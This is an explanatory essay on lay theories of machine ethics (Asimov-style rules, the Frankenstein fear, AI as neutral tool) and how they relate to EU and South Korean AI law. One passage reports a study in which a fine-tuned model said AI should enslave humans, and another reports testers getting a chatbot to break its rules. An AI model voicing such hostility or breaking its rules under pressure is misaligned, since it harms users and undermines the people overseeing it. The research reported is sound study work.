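# Public folk theories of machine ethics and their influence on AI legislation

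## What a folk theory of machine ethics is and how researchers find one

A folk theory of machine ethics is an everyday explanation of what makes a machine act rightly or wrongly, and who is responsible when it acts wrongly. People hold such theories without training in artificial intelligence (AI), and use them to predict what a system will do, judge it and decide whom to blame. Three common theories are that a machine is safe if it has the right rules, that a created mind will escape its maker's control, and that AI is a neutral tool that is dangerous only when bad people use it. Most legislators have no training in AI either. If they reason from the same theories as their voters, those theories could influence which dangers a law addresses and how.

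### How people think a thermostat works

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, calls a theory "folk" when a social group shares it and its members learn it from daily experience or from one another. It counts as a "theory" because people apply one abstract idea to many similar situations, make predictions from it and act on it. Specialists instead learn their theories from scientific literature and controlled experiments.

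Kempton interviewed Michigan residents about their thermostats. Some thought that the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. Kempton called this the feedback theory, and heating engineers regard it as simplified but essentially right. Others thought that the dial controls how fast heat flows, as a tap controls water. A man whom Kempton calls Bill compared it to a car's gas pedal. This is the valve theory, and it is wrong about the mechanism, because the furnace runs at one speed whatever the setting. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but the estimate is based on only a dozen interviewees, the residents of 38 houses in Wales and 43 college students in Massachusetts.

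People who hold the valve theory still heat their homes rather well. They correctly expect a higher setting to burn more fuel, though the actual reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. So they turn the dial down at night and save money. One woman's husband, who reasoned from the feedback theory, insisted that this saved nothing because the furnace would have to reheat the whole house in the morning. He understood the device better but drew a worse conclusion. The valve theory also leads people to adjust the dial a lot when they don't need to, and to waste some fuel when they forget to turn it back.

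Bill's theory was also hard to change. Under questioning he worked out part of the feedback theory, but seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits. He sometimes left the dial low because turning it up high felt sinful to him, so his behaviour alone would not have revealed his theory. Kempton had automatic records of thermostat settings from 26 houses in New Jersey, but no interviews with the residents, so he partly had to guess how their theories affected the settings. A later field trial, *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, followed 47 flats for a year. In about a quarter of them, the residents hardly touched the controls, so there was little behaviour from which to infer a theory.

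### Mental models, cultural models and frames

A folk theory differs from a mental model, which is one person's inner picture of how a thing works, which they use to reason about it. Jones, Ross and colleagues (2011) stress in *Mental models* that individuals build this picture from their own experiences and perceptions. A folk theory can also include beliefs about the motives of a system's builders, as Popowski et al. (2026) note in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. For instance, people may believe that a platform's goals conflict with those of its users. Such beliefs matter for machine ethics because much of the disagreement there is about motives.

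Researchers often use "mental model" and "folk theory" interchangeably and measure them in ways that are hard to compare, according to Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*. Their review of 88 studies found two different aims. Some researchers test how well people understand a particular system, while others look for lay theories about a whole class of systems. Only the second kind of study is relevant to what people think makes machines in general behave.

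A cultural model, which some researchers call a mindset, is a mental model that a society widely shares and mostly takes for granted. FrameWorks Institute's *6 Things to Know about Cultural Mindsets* (2024) distinguishes mindsets from opinions. In its example, "people should exercise regularly" is an opinion that rests on the assumption that each person's circumstances result from their own choices. People hold many such assumptions at once, including conflicting ones, and draw on different ones for different subjects.

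In the standard account, given in Entman's *Framing* (1993), to frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them stand out, so as to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. American news in the cold war, for example, tended to present a foreign civil war as a problem that communist rebels had caused and that American support for the other side would solve. Frames can greatly change people's choices. Entman describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a programme and a gamble to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% chose the programme when it was described as saving 200 people for certain, and 22% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

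### The three views, misuse and loss of control

On the rule-list view, a machine is safe if its makers give it the right list of rules. If it does harm, they, on this view, left out a rule or wrote one badly, and they can fix the problem by improving the list.

People who hold the Frankenstein view believe that a created mind will turn on its maker or escape control. They think good intentions do not prevent this, because the danger comes from making such a mind at all.

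On the bad-actors view, AI is a neutral tool and harm comes only from people who intend it, so the sensible response is to stop and punish those people.

One person can hold all three views and use each on a different occasion, but the views concern different dangers. The bad-actors view is about misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Someone with the Frankenstein view expects loss of control, which is harm from a system that acts in ways its developer and user did not intend and cannot readily stop.

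Experts also distinguish misuse from loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks under malicious use. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability. A third category, systemic risks, includes effects on jobs and human autonomy. It doesn't fit neatly into any of the three folk theories, because these harms can occur without a malicious person or a machine that rebels.

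Expert definitions of loss of control are stricter than everyday usage. Under the safety report's definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, a system is outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases in which people passively cede control as well as cases in which a system undermines it, and adds that humans might cause loss of control by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system. In that last case, a person's choice and a machine's behaviour both help explain the loss of control, so the two dangers are less distinct than they are in the folk theories.

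### Four ways of finding a folk theory

Asking people about a theory can put it into their heads. FrameWorks Institute's *Measuring Mindset Shifts and Evaluating Mindset Shift Efforts* (2020) treats this as the field's basic difficulty, because once an interviewer states an assumption, nobody can tell whether the respondent already held it or how often they would have relied on it unprompted. Each research method deals with this problem differently.

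In long interviews, researchers ask open-ended questions and look for patterns in the answers. They guess at the assumption that would produce those patterns, then go back to the transcripts to test the guess. If someone always reaches for the same idea first, that idea is probably important to them. Interviews are the best way to see how a person's ideas fit together, as when Bill's comparison of the thermostat to a gas pedal fit the way he used the dial. But the samples are too small to estimate what percentage of a country holds a view or to compare groups within it. The questions can also prompt ideas that people wouldn't have raised themselves. Bill said of the feedback theory that Kempton's "questioning forced it upon me".

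Researchers can put an open-ended survey question to hundreds or thousands of people, who answer in their own words. This keeps the respondents' vocabulary and still yields numbers, but the answers are short and researchers cannot follow them up. The setting of the question also affects the answers. *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) reports two national US surveys on lay definitions of AI, one about the workplace and one about daily life. Workers wrote mostly about efficiency and automation, while the general public named a variety of everyday technologies. The two surveys drew on different groups, which may explain part of the difference, but researchers should still be wary of treating any one definition as what people "really" think AI is.

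Closed questions offer ready-made answers, usually to a representative sample. They allow precise comparison between groups, years and countries, which is why cross-national polls rely on them. Here the prompting problem is at its worst, because the question itself supplies the idea. FrameWorks Institute suggests three partial ways round it:

- Researchers can state the theory and ask for agreement. Low agreement is the more informative result: people who reject an idea when they see it are unlikely to reason from it, whereas people who accept it may never have thought of it before.
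- They can make respondents choose between two rival theories, which shows a preference but not whether either idea was there beforehand.
- They can ask about opinions that would follow from the theory. To study the rule-list view, a survey might ask how far an accident was due to missing instructions, to the user or to the system itself.

Wording can change the results of any of these methods. Entman cites American survey research in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. People also find it hard to report what they believe an AI system is. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), researchers therefore often ask whether a system can have intentions, remember things or feel tired, and check which answers tend to go together.

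Content analysis studies texts instead of questioning the public. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) collected 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets that mentioned AI or related terms, used software to find recurring topics, and discussed the topics with AI professionals in 57 interviews. They describe three ongoing debates. The debate about method is over whether AI is a top-down expert system or something whose abilities emerge from massive computation. Views in the debate about mind range from AI as a passive tool to AI as a humanlike "digital mind". The debate about morality is especially about whether to slow development down. The rule-list view is near one end of the debate about method, and the bad-actors view is near the "tool" end of the debate about mind.

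These writers are numerous and wrote unprompted, but they are journalists and verified Twitter users writing in English, and the interviewees work in the industry. A more serious limit, which Entman identified decades earlier, is that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced any reader.

### From a sentence to a category

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), the largest open-ended study of how Americans picture AI, Cheng, Lee and colleagues recruited 12,933 people in the United States through an online survey platform, in twelve monthly rounds between May 2023 and August 2024. The sample matched the population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. Participants read that people sometimes use metaphors for abstract things, then answered the question "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" by completing a sentence of the form "AI is like … because …". The team removed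 unusable answers, including 276 that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, which left 11,790.

Turning those sentences into categories took several steps:

1. The researchers deleted words that appear everywhere, such as "AI", so that the software would group answers by meaning and not by phrasing.
2. A language model converted each answer into a list of 768 numbers, in such a way that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers then compressed each list to 20 numbers.
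3. A clustering program looked for places where many answers lay close together. Nobody told it how many groups to find, and it could leave an answer out. It produced 50 clusters, which held about 80% of the answers.
4. The team read the clusters and merged those that seemed to express one idea. A cluster about stringing ideas together and another about a chef combining ingredients became "synthesizer". Twenty groups resulted.
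5. For each answer left over, the software measured how close it lay to the average of every group and placed it in the nearest one if the similarity exceeded 0.6, a threshold that the researchers chose by inspecting examples.

In the end, 10,629 answers belonged to a group and roughly a tenth did not. A computer did most of the sorting, but people decided which clusters belonged together, what to call them and how close an answer had to be to count as a match, so another team might have grouped the answers differently.

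| Group | Share of answers | From a participant's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | 10% | "like the engine on a car" |
| Brain | 10% | "like an external brain you can access" |
| Robot | 8% | "tries to think because it processes information but has no feelings" |
| Genie | 4% | "it can create positive and negative things" |
| God | 1% | "It knows everything" |
| Thief | 0.5% | "uses others writings, drawings, and creativity" |

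Cheng and colleagues asked people how AI works. They did not ask what makes it dangerous or who is to blame when it does harm, so the first row can't be read as support for the bad-actors view, or the robots and genies as support for the Frankenstein view. Someone who compares AI to a calculator may not believe that only criminals make it harmful. The groups also mix attitudes. "Animal", at 2%, includes both a dog that learns tricks and a tame wolf that might be dangerous, and "robot" includes the Terminator alongside much milder machines. When the researchers scored every answer for warmth (how friendly and well-intentioned the description sounded), only "thief" had a negative average. People who wrote about genies mostly had the magic in mind.

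Over the study period, the share of metaphors that treated AI as humanlike rose by 34%, and average warmth rose by 41%. The metaphor groups also helped modestly to predict how much a person trusted AI. Age, gender, race, time and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphor groups raised that to 15%. People who used "God" or "brain" metaphors tended to trust AI more, and those who used "thief" metaphors tended to trust it less. The researchers make no causal claims about these findings, and the data cover only one country and end in August 2024.

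### From public view to law

For a folk theory to affect legislation, four conditions must hold. First, members of the public must have a view of what makes AI dangerous. Second, legislators must share that view, or act on it because their voters hold it. Third, the view must lead legislators to put one risk ahead of others. Fourth, it must then lead them to find one remedy more credible than the rest, whether that is a ban, a duty on developers, a penalty or a power to shut a system down.

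There is some reason to expect folk theories to influence AI legislation. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) argues that mental models drawn from cultural narratives include expectations about how AI will behave, and that policymakers, like everyone else, act on such models. This influence is harder to establish in a given case. FrameWorks Institute cautions that when a hoped-for law follows a shift in public thinking, this does not prove that the shift contributed to the law, because many other things influence policy. It suggests interviewing policymakers about how their own thinking changed. Legislators can also influence the public. Entman, drawing on the political scientist John Zaller, describes political elites as controlling how issues are framed, in which case the public may be repeating what it heard from legislators.

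One of these links can also fail while the others hold. A legislator who holds the bad-actors view would be expected to put misuse first and favor criminal penalties, while one who holds the Frankenstein view would be expected to put loss of control first and favor a power to shut systems down. But a legislator who shares the public's fear of runaway machines may still vote for criminal penalties because a criminal statute already exists and is easy to amend.

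## The view that a machine is safe if it has the right rules

The best-known rules for machines come from fiction. In the short story "Runabout" (1942), Isaac Asimov gave robots three laws, in order of priority. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. Asimov later added a "zeroth" law, which takes priority over the others and forbids a robot to harm humanity or let it come to harm.

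The laws contain every part of the rule-list view: the makers build the rules in, the machine cannot choose to disobey, and the ranking is supposed to settle conflicts. But most of Asimov's plots depend on something going wrong. In "Runabout", a man on Mercury casually orders a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous to it. Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened its third law. Even in this original story, the rules work as weights that can cancel out. The danger outweighs the order near the pool but not further away, so Speedy circles the pool at the distance where the two balance. It stops only when the man's partner risks his own life, which brings the first law into play.

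### The case for a list

People can read a written rule and object to it before the machine harms anyone, and after any harm they can compare the rule with what the machine did. If a company says only that its machine has good judgement, outsiders have little to check. Rules also make behaviour easier to predict, and a tester can write a thousand cases and count how often the machine breaks each rule.

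Everyday experience supports the view too. A microwave oven stops when someone opens the door, and a lift does not move while its doors are open. Engineers made these machines safe by finding the dangerous situations and writing a rule for each.

Societies also govern people and companies, whose motives they cannot inspect, largely through rules that legislators write. But these rules work partly because judges decide the cases they leave open. In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but someone has to decide whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars.

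AI companies now train their models on written principles, which might seem to settle the matter in favor of the rule-list view. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described one method in *Constitutional AI* (2022):

1. A model answers a harmful request.
2. It receives one of 16 written principles, criticizes its answer in the light of that principle and rewrites it. The researchers train the model on the rewritten answers.
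3. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The researchers use these choices as the reward signal in a further round of training.

OpenAI first published its rulebook, the Model Spec, in 2024. Like Asimov's laws, it has a ranking, in which the company's rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'.

Anthropic, one of the companies with the most experience of training models on written principles, has since moved away from lists. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company grants that rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to talk a model out of. But it relies mainly on cultivating values and judgement, because rules do not cover every situation. It keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions only for the worst cases, such as helping someone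 build weapons that could cause mass casualties.

### Whether people judge machines by rules

No survey seems to have asked people directly whether a machine with the right list of rules would be safe. The closest evidence is from experiments on what people want machines to do in moral dilemmas and whether people trust those machines.

*Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read about a runaway train carrying four miners towards a wall. A repair worker could divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one miner. The worker was a human for some participants and a robot for others, and they judged whether the worker's choice was permissible, wrong or blameworthy. Participants had a stronger expectation that the robot should sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed it more than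 the human if it did nothing. They blamed the human more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone. In a 2016 follow-up, Malle and colleagues found that people judged a humanlike robot much as they judged a person, and that judgments of robots and humans differed mainly when the robot looked mechanical.

If people pictured a robot as bound by a rule against killing, they should have wanted it to leave the switch alone, but apparently they wanted it to count lives. This is weaker evidence against the rule-list view than it looks, because a programmer could also write "save the larger number" as a rule. Malle and colleagues tested which behaviour people think is right for a machine, not where they think right behaviour comes from, which is what the rule-list view is about.

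The same problem limits the largest study in the field. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues built a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. Each scenario offered two outcomes, which varied in nine ways, including the number of people, their age and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They had a weaker preference for sparing people who were crossing legally, and they cared little whether the car stayed on course or swerved.

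The respondents chose to visit the site, and most were college-educated men in their twenties and thirties, so the results do not represent any country's population. They also could not reject the premise that somebody decides in advance whom a car will spare. That premise is close to the rule-list view, so the study cannot show whether people hold that view, but it does show how hard it would be to agree on the list. Awad and colleagues compared the answers with the rules that a German government commission had drawn up for automated driving in 2017. Like the respondents, the commission put human life above animal life, but it forbade any distinction by age, so the respondents' third-strongest preference would have broken an official rule. Preferences also varied by country. For example, respondents from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed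 illegally.

Two later studies examined advice. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants rated human and robot advisors who recommended either acting or doing nothing. For "capacity trust", or trust in an advisor's competence, the robot scored higher than the human when the advice was to act (5.15 to 4.66 on a scale from 0 to 7). It scored lower when the advice was to do nothing (3.86 to 4.19), though that difference could be due to chance. Overall trust in the robot and the human did not clearly differ when they advised acting, but participants trusted the robot less than the human when the advice was to do nothing. This fits Malle and colleagues' finding that people seem to hold inaction against a robot more than against a person.

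In four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett (2025) found that people expected AI advisors to be utilitarian, meaning that they would recommend whatever does the most good overall. But people trusted both human and AI advisors less when their advice was utilitarian, and they trusted AI advisors less than human ones in general. So people may expect a machine to weigh outcomes, and even blame it for not doing so, without wanting to take moral advice from it.

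The best evidence that people like machines as rule-followers comes from Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* They distinguish making a moral decision from "moral compliance", which is upholding a rule someone else has made. For instance, a clothing company might use AI to apply a ban on forced labour to every supplier and keep a record, without having it decide whether forced labour is wrong. Across five studies, people rated AI above humans in this kind of role. In the last study, with 302 participants, AI scored 46.89 on average for upholding rules and 34.47 for making moral decisions.

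Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the preference to beliefs about motives. People suspect that a human compliance officer may bend the rules for money, status or a friend in the sales department, and they think an AI has no such reasons. This is sensible but limited support for the rule-list view. It is partly a judgement about humans, since it compares the AI with an official who might be corrupt. It also assumes that the rules are already right and easy to apply, which is the most doubtful part of the rule-list view.

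### "Do not harm a human" in an emergency department

Suppose a hospital installs a system that decides the order in which patients see a doctor, and its makers give it the first part of Asimov's first law, which forbids harming a human.

The makers first have to define "harm". A needle hurts, chest compressions can break ribs, and chemotherapy is poisonous, yet patients would die in a hospital that avoided all of these. If "harm" means leaving a patient worse off overall, the system must predict what would have happened without treatment. It also needs a way to compare a broken rib with a small risk of death. The makers have to define "human" too, because a system that treats a pregnant woman needs a rule for whether the fetus counts as one.

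Suppose two patients arrive and only one doctor is free. Patient A has a 20% chance of dying if the doctor treats her first and a 60% chance if she waits. Patient B's chances are 5% and 30%. If A goes first, the expected number of deaths is 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. If B goes first, it is 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65. A system that minimizes deaths would choose A. But suppose A is 88 and would live about three more years, while B is 30 and would live about 50. Treating A first cuts her risk by 40 percentage points, which is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 expected years of life. Treating B first cuts B's risk by 25 points, which is worth 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 years. A system that maximizes years of life would choose B. The makers can't determine from the rule "Do not harm a human" whether to count deaths or years of life. Visitors to the Moral Machine site would probably have favored B, and a rule like the German commission's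 would forbid using age to decide.

The clause on inaction makes things worse, because whichever patient waits may come to harm as a result of the system not putting her first, so either choice breaks the law. The clause also sets no limit on when the system must step in. Taken literally, it would require the system to overrule a nurse who sends a patient home too early, or to pull a surgeon out of a less urgent operation. The makers could delete the clause, but then a system that left everyone in the waiting room would still obey the law. Asimov raised this problem in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), where a scientist points out that a robot without the clause could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall on him.

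Hospitals and ambulance crews use rules for triage, and those rules work. Under START, an American method for disasters with many casualties, a rescuer sends anyone who can walk to one side. The rescuer gives top priority to anyone who breathes more than 30 times a minute or cannot follow a simple command. If an adult isn't breathing even after the rescuer opens the airway, the rescuer moves on. That last rule breaks Asimov's clause on inaction. START works because rescuers can see or count the signs it relies on, and because doctors settled the painful trade-off before the disaster. The rule-list view is most convincing in cases like this, where people have already made the moral decisions that the rules record.

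### Why a trained model does not execute a rule

Even a perfect rule would work differently in a modern AI system than most people would expect. In a triage program, a line of code could mark a patient as urgent if their breathing rate is above 30. The computer would apply that line the same way to every patient, and anyone who could read the code could find and correct it.

A language model consists of billions of numbers, which training adjusts so that the model produces better outputs on a vast set of examples. When it answers, it calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is and usually picks a likely one. Developers can use a written rule to decide which outputs to reward in training, or include it in the text the model reads before answering. Either way, the rule makes some answers more likely and others less. Nobody can open the model and read the rule there, as they could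 in a conventional program's code.

A computer executes a correct line of code every time, but a chatbot trained to follow a rule sometimes breaks it. In an early test, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained a chatbot called Sparrow on 23 rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human. When people deliberately tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. Newer models do better, but developers still measure how often a model follows its rules.

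Training on a rule can also teach a model more than the rule. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic gives the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone is upset, even when this isn't in the person's interest. The training might also teach the model that it cares more about covering itself than about helping people, which could affect its behavior elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code that made no mention of ethics. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers, including statements that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. If narrow training can have such broad effects, developers cannot assume that a model has learned only the rules on their list.

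Engineers can still use ordinary code to restrict what a model does. A hospital could let the model suggest the order in which patients are seen, while a separate program prevents it from discharging anyone or changing a dose. The program executes its rules, and the model cannot reinterpret them. But this only works for actions a program can recognize. A program can check whether a dose is above a limit, but it has no simple test for whether a suggestion will harm someone.

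### The European Parliament's answer to Asimov

A good reply to these objections is that rules can bind the people who make and use machines. Engineers and hospital managers can understand a vague word, ask a lawyer about it and go to court over it, and courts can punish them if they break the law. The rules remain public and checkable, which is much of their appeal, and nobody has to define "harm" in code.

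The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (February 2017) asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, for legislation on robots and AI. In the first of its recitals, the statements that explain a text's background, Parliament wrote that people have "fantasised" about building intelligent machines, from Frankenstein's monster and Pygmalion to the Golem of Prague. In Recital T, it held that Asimov's laws are directed at the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code.

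Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist, had drafted the text for the Committee on Legal Affairs. Her draft went further in places, and her colleagues argued over the wording, as the committee's list of amendments shows (European Parliament, *Amendment 1*, 2016).

| Subject | Delvaux's draft | Amendments from members | Adopted text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frankenstein | People have long fantasised about intelligent machines | Two proposals to delete the passage, one to add that people also feared such machines | Unchanged |
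| Loss of control | Within decades AI could surpass human intellect and threaten humanity's control of "its own creation", and even its survival | Proposals to delete the passage, to keep only the first claim, or to soften it | AI could surpass human intellect in the long term; nothing about control or survival |
| Asimov's laws | They address makers and operators until robots become self-aware, "if ever" | One proposal to delete the passage, one to subject robots' self-learning to the laws | They address makers and operators, including those of self-learning robots; nothing about self-awareness |

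Three liberals, including Kaja Kallas, later prime minister of Estonia, wanted to delete both the Frankenstein passage and the warning about control. Delvaux proposed replacing "a few decades" with a "long-term perspective". The members kept the harmless literary allusion but cut the warning, which stated the Frankenstein view. Therese Comodini Cachia and Michał Boni wanted Asimov's laws to govern how robots learn, which would have moved the text back towards rules for the machine. The committee adopted their mention of self-learning robots but still addressed the laws to people, and it dropped the idea that the laws might one day apply directly to self-aware robots.

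According to the minutes of the full chamber (European Parliament (2017)), the liberal group asked for separate votes on both literary passages, and a nationalist group also asked for one on the Frankenstein passage. A separate vote lets members remove a passage without rejecting the whole text. Both passages survived, but the minutes give no count for either. The Asimov passage moved from recital U to recital T only because members had voted, 302 to 288, to remove an earlier recital on job losses and a possible robot tax.

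*Civil law rules on robotics*, the European Parliament's online summary, wrongly gives the final vote as 451 in favor, 138 against and 20 abstentions. In the minutes, those figures are for the vote on the second half of recital AD, which concerns liability for damage caused by robots. The roll call on the whole resolution was 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. Parliament's press release that day, *Saadikud soovivad uusi robootikat käsitlevaid õigusnorme* (2017), and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* both give the correct figures. The difference matters because a formal request for legislation needs a majority of all members, which was then 376 of 751. The resolution received 20 more votes than it needed, but the mistaken figure makes that margin look like 75.

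The resolution put its rules for people in an annexed charter, which contained a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. According to the committee-stage account in Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence*, one recommendation was that designers include "kill" switches for emergencies. This turns a rule about how a machine behaves into a rule about how it is built, which an inspector can check. But the code was voluntary, so it lacked the penalties that make it worth addressing rules to people.

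In its most disputed proposal, Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for repairing damage they cause. Some members tried to delete this proposal but lost by 285 votes to 313. Parliament had declined to address Asimov's laws to robots, yet in the same text it considered making robots legally responsible. The two positions fit together awkwardly, but they are compatible, since legal status for a robot would mainly decide who pays (a company is also a legal person).

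### What reached the AI Act

The Commission did not have to follow the resolution, but it had to give reasons if it refused. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, Parliament heard in the debate before the vote that EU law on robots already existed, such as the rules on machinery and product safety. The Commission proposed its general law on AI only in 2021, and the EU adopted it as the AI Act in 2024.

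Neither Frankenstein nor Asimov appears in the Act, and nor do electronic persons. The idea that the rules address people does. Article 5 lists prohibited practices, and each ban applies to companies or authorities that sell an AI system, put it into service or use it in a certain way. As adopted in 2024, the list has eight entries:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, where this causes significant harm
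- exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in the same way
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
- reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
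- sorting people by biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person

A company that breaks one of these bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The 2017 resolution's influence on the Act is easy to overstate. The resolution called for special attention to robots' emotional effects on children, the elderly and people with disabilities, and the Act bans exploiting age and disability. The resolution also called for advanced robots to have a "black box" that records what they do, and the Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs. But the Commission's 2021 explanation of its proposal credited resolutions that Parliament had passed in October 2020, and most of the prohibited practices,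 such as social scoring, have no counterpart in the 2017 text. The Act does clearly keep the 2017 resolution's choice of whom to bind.

The list of bans has the same trouble with words like "harm". The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the eight entries are well over a hundred pages long, and courts will have to settle what they leave unclear. A legal system can tolerate this because people can argue about a rule's meaning before anyone has to obey it in a particular case. The Act classes emergency triage systems as high-risk and requires their developers to manage risks, check their data, keep documentation and arrange for human oversight, but it gives machines no general rule against harm. The hospital and its doctors still decide whether patient A or patient B goes first.

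### South Korea's robot ethics charter

South Korea set out to write rules for robots a decade before the European Parliament did. In 2007 its Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced a robot ethics charter and appointed a small team, including futurists and a science fiction writer, to draft it. Under the draft, robots were to obey humans as friends, helpers and partners, and not to hurt them. Manufacturers were to build robots that respected human dignity. Users were to treat robots as friends and not to modify them illegally or abuse them.

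The first of these is nearly Asimov's first two laws, and nobody explained how a robot would follow it. The government never proclaimed that draft. South Korea's 2008 law to promote intelligent robots provided for a charter but defined it as a code of conduct for the people who develop, make and use the robots. The legislature thus directed the charter at people instead of robots nine years before the European Parliament explained why such rules should be directed at people. The country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, likewise places its duties on businesses that develop or offer AI.

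## The view that the creation will escape its maker

In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818), a young scientist, Victor Frankenstein, assembles a living being and flees from it in horror. Nearly two years later it kills his young brother. A court condemns a servant, Justine, for the murder. Victor insists that she is innocent but tells nobody about the creature, because he expects them to think him mad. More deaths follow, and Victor dies in the Arctic while pursuing the creature.

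People who apply this story to machines usually combine four beliefs. They believe that the machine has a will of its own or will develop one, and that its maker overreached by attempting something humans should leave alone. They also believe that the maker will permanently lose control of the machine, and that the maker or everyone will suffer as a result.

People can hold some of these beliefs without the others. Residents near a chemical plant may fear that its operators will lose control without thinking that the plant has a will. Someone who thinks it is sinful to make a mind may object just as strongly to an obedient one. In 2017 the European Parliament kept its reference to Frankenstein's monster but cut the warning about control, the concern that regulators could do the most to address.

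### Overreach or neglect

The creature gives a different account of what went wrong. When he meets Victor on a glacier, he says, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." He offers to leave people in peace if Victor will do his duty towards him. Victor had meant to kill him but agrees to listen, and recalls feeling for the first time what a creator owes his creature.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour took up this reading in a 2012 essay, "Love Your Monsters". In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, he argues that Victor's crime was that "he abandoned the creature to itself", not that he invented it. Latour wants people to care for their technologies as they do for their children.

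The essay in The New Atlantis replies that Latour gives too little weight to Victor's ambition. Victor dreams of founding a new species and being its benefactor, so while working he never thinks of the creature as someone who will need him. On this reading, he neglects the creature because he overreached. The essay is about embryo research, but its argument applies easily to a company in too much of a hurry to plan for what happens after it switches a system on.

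The two readings suggest different remedies. If the fault was overreach, people should not build such a machine, and the obvious law is a ban or a moratorium. If the fault was neglect, people may build it but must test, monitor and repair it, and report problems to the authorities. Victor also fails to tell the authorities about his creature, and Justine dies as a result. Both readings appear in arguments about AI. Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters* contrasts Elon Musk's warning that AI developers are summoning a devil with Latour's advice to love the monster.

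### How far people hold the view

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. Only the 85% who had heard of AI were asked about eight common stories about it. They rated their feelings about each story and its likelihood on scales from 1 to 10, and the table counts ratings within the three scores at the relevant end of each scale.

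| Story | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obsolescence: machines replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease: computers do more everyday tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
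| Alienation: people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality: AI transforms medicine so that people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity: people become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

"Uprising" is the closest to the Frankenstein view. Many people knew it and disliked it, and 30% thought it likely, while 16% thought it unlikely. But the statement mentioned only power, not a will, hostility or a maker who went too far, so a respondent could have agreed with it because computers already beat people at chess. The 30% therefore can't be taken as the share of Britons who held the whole view.

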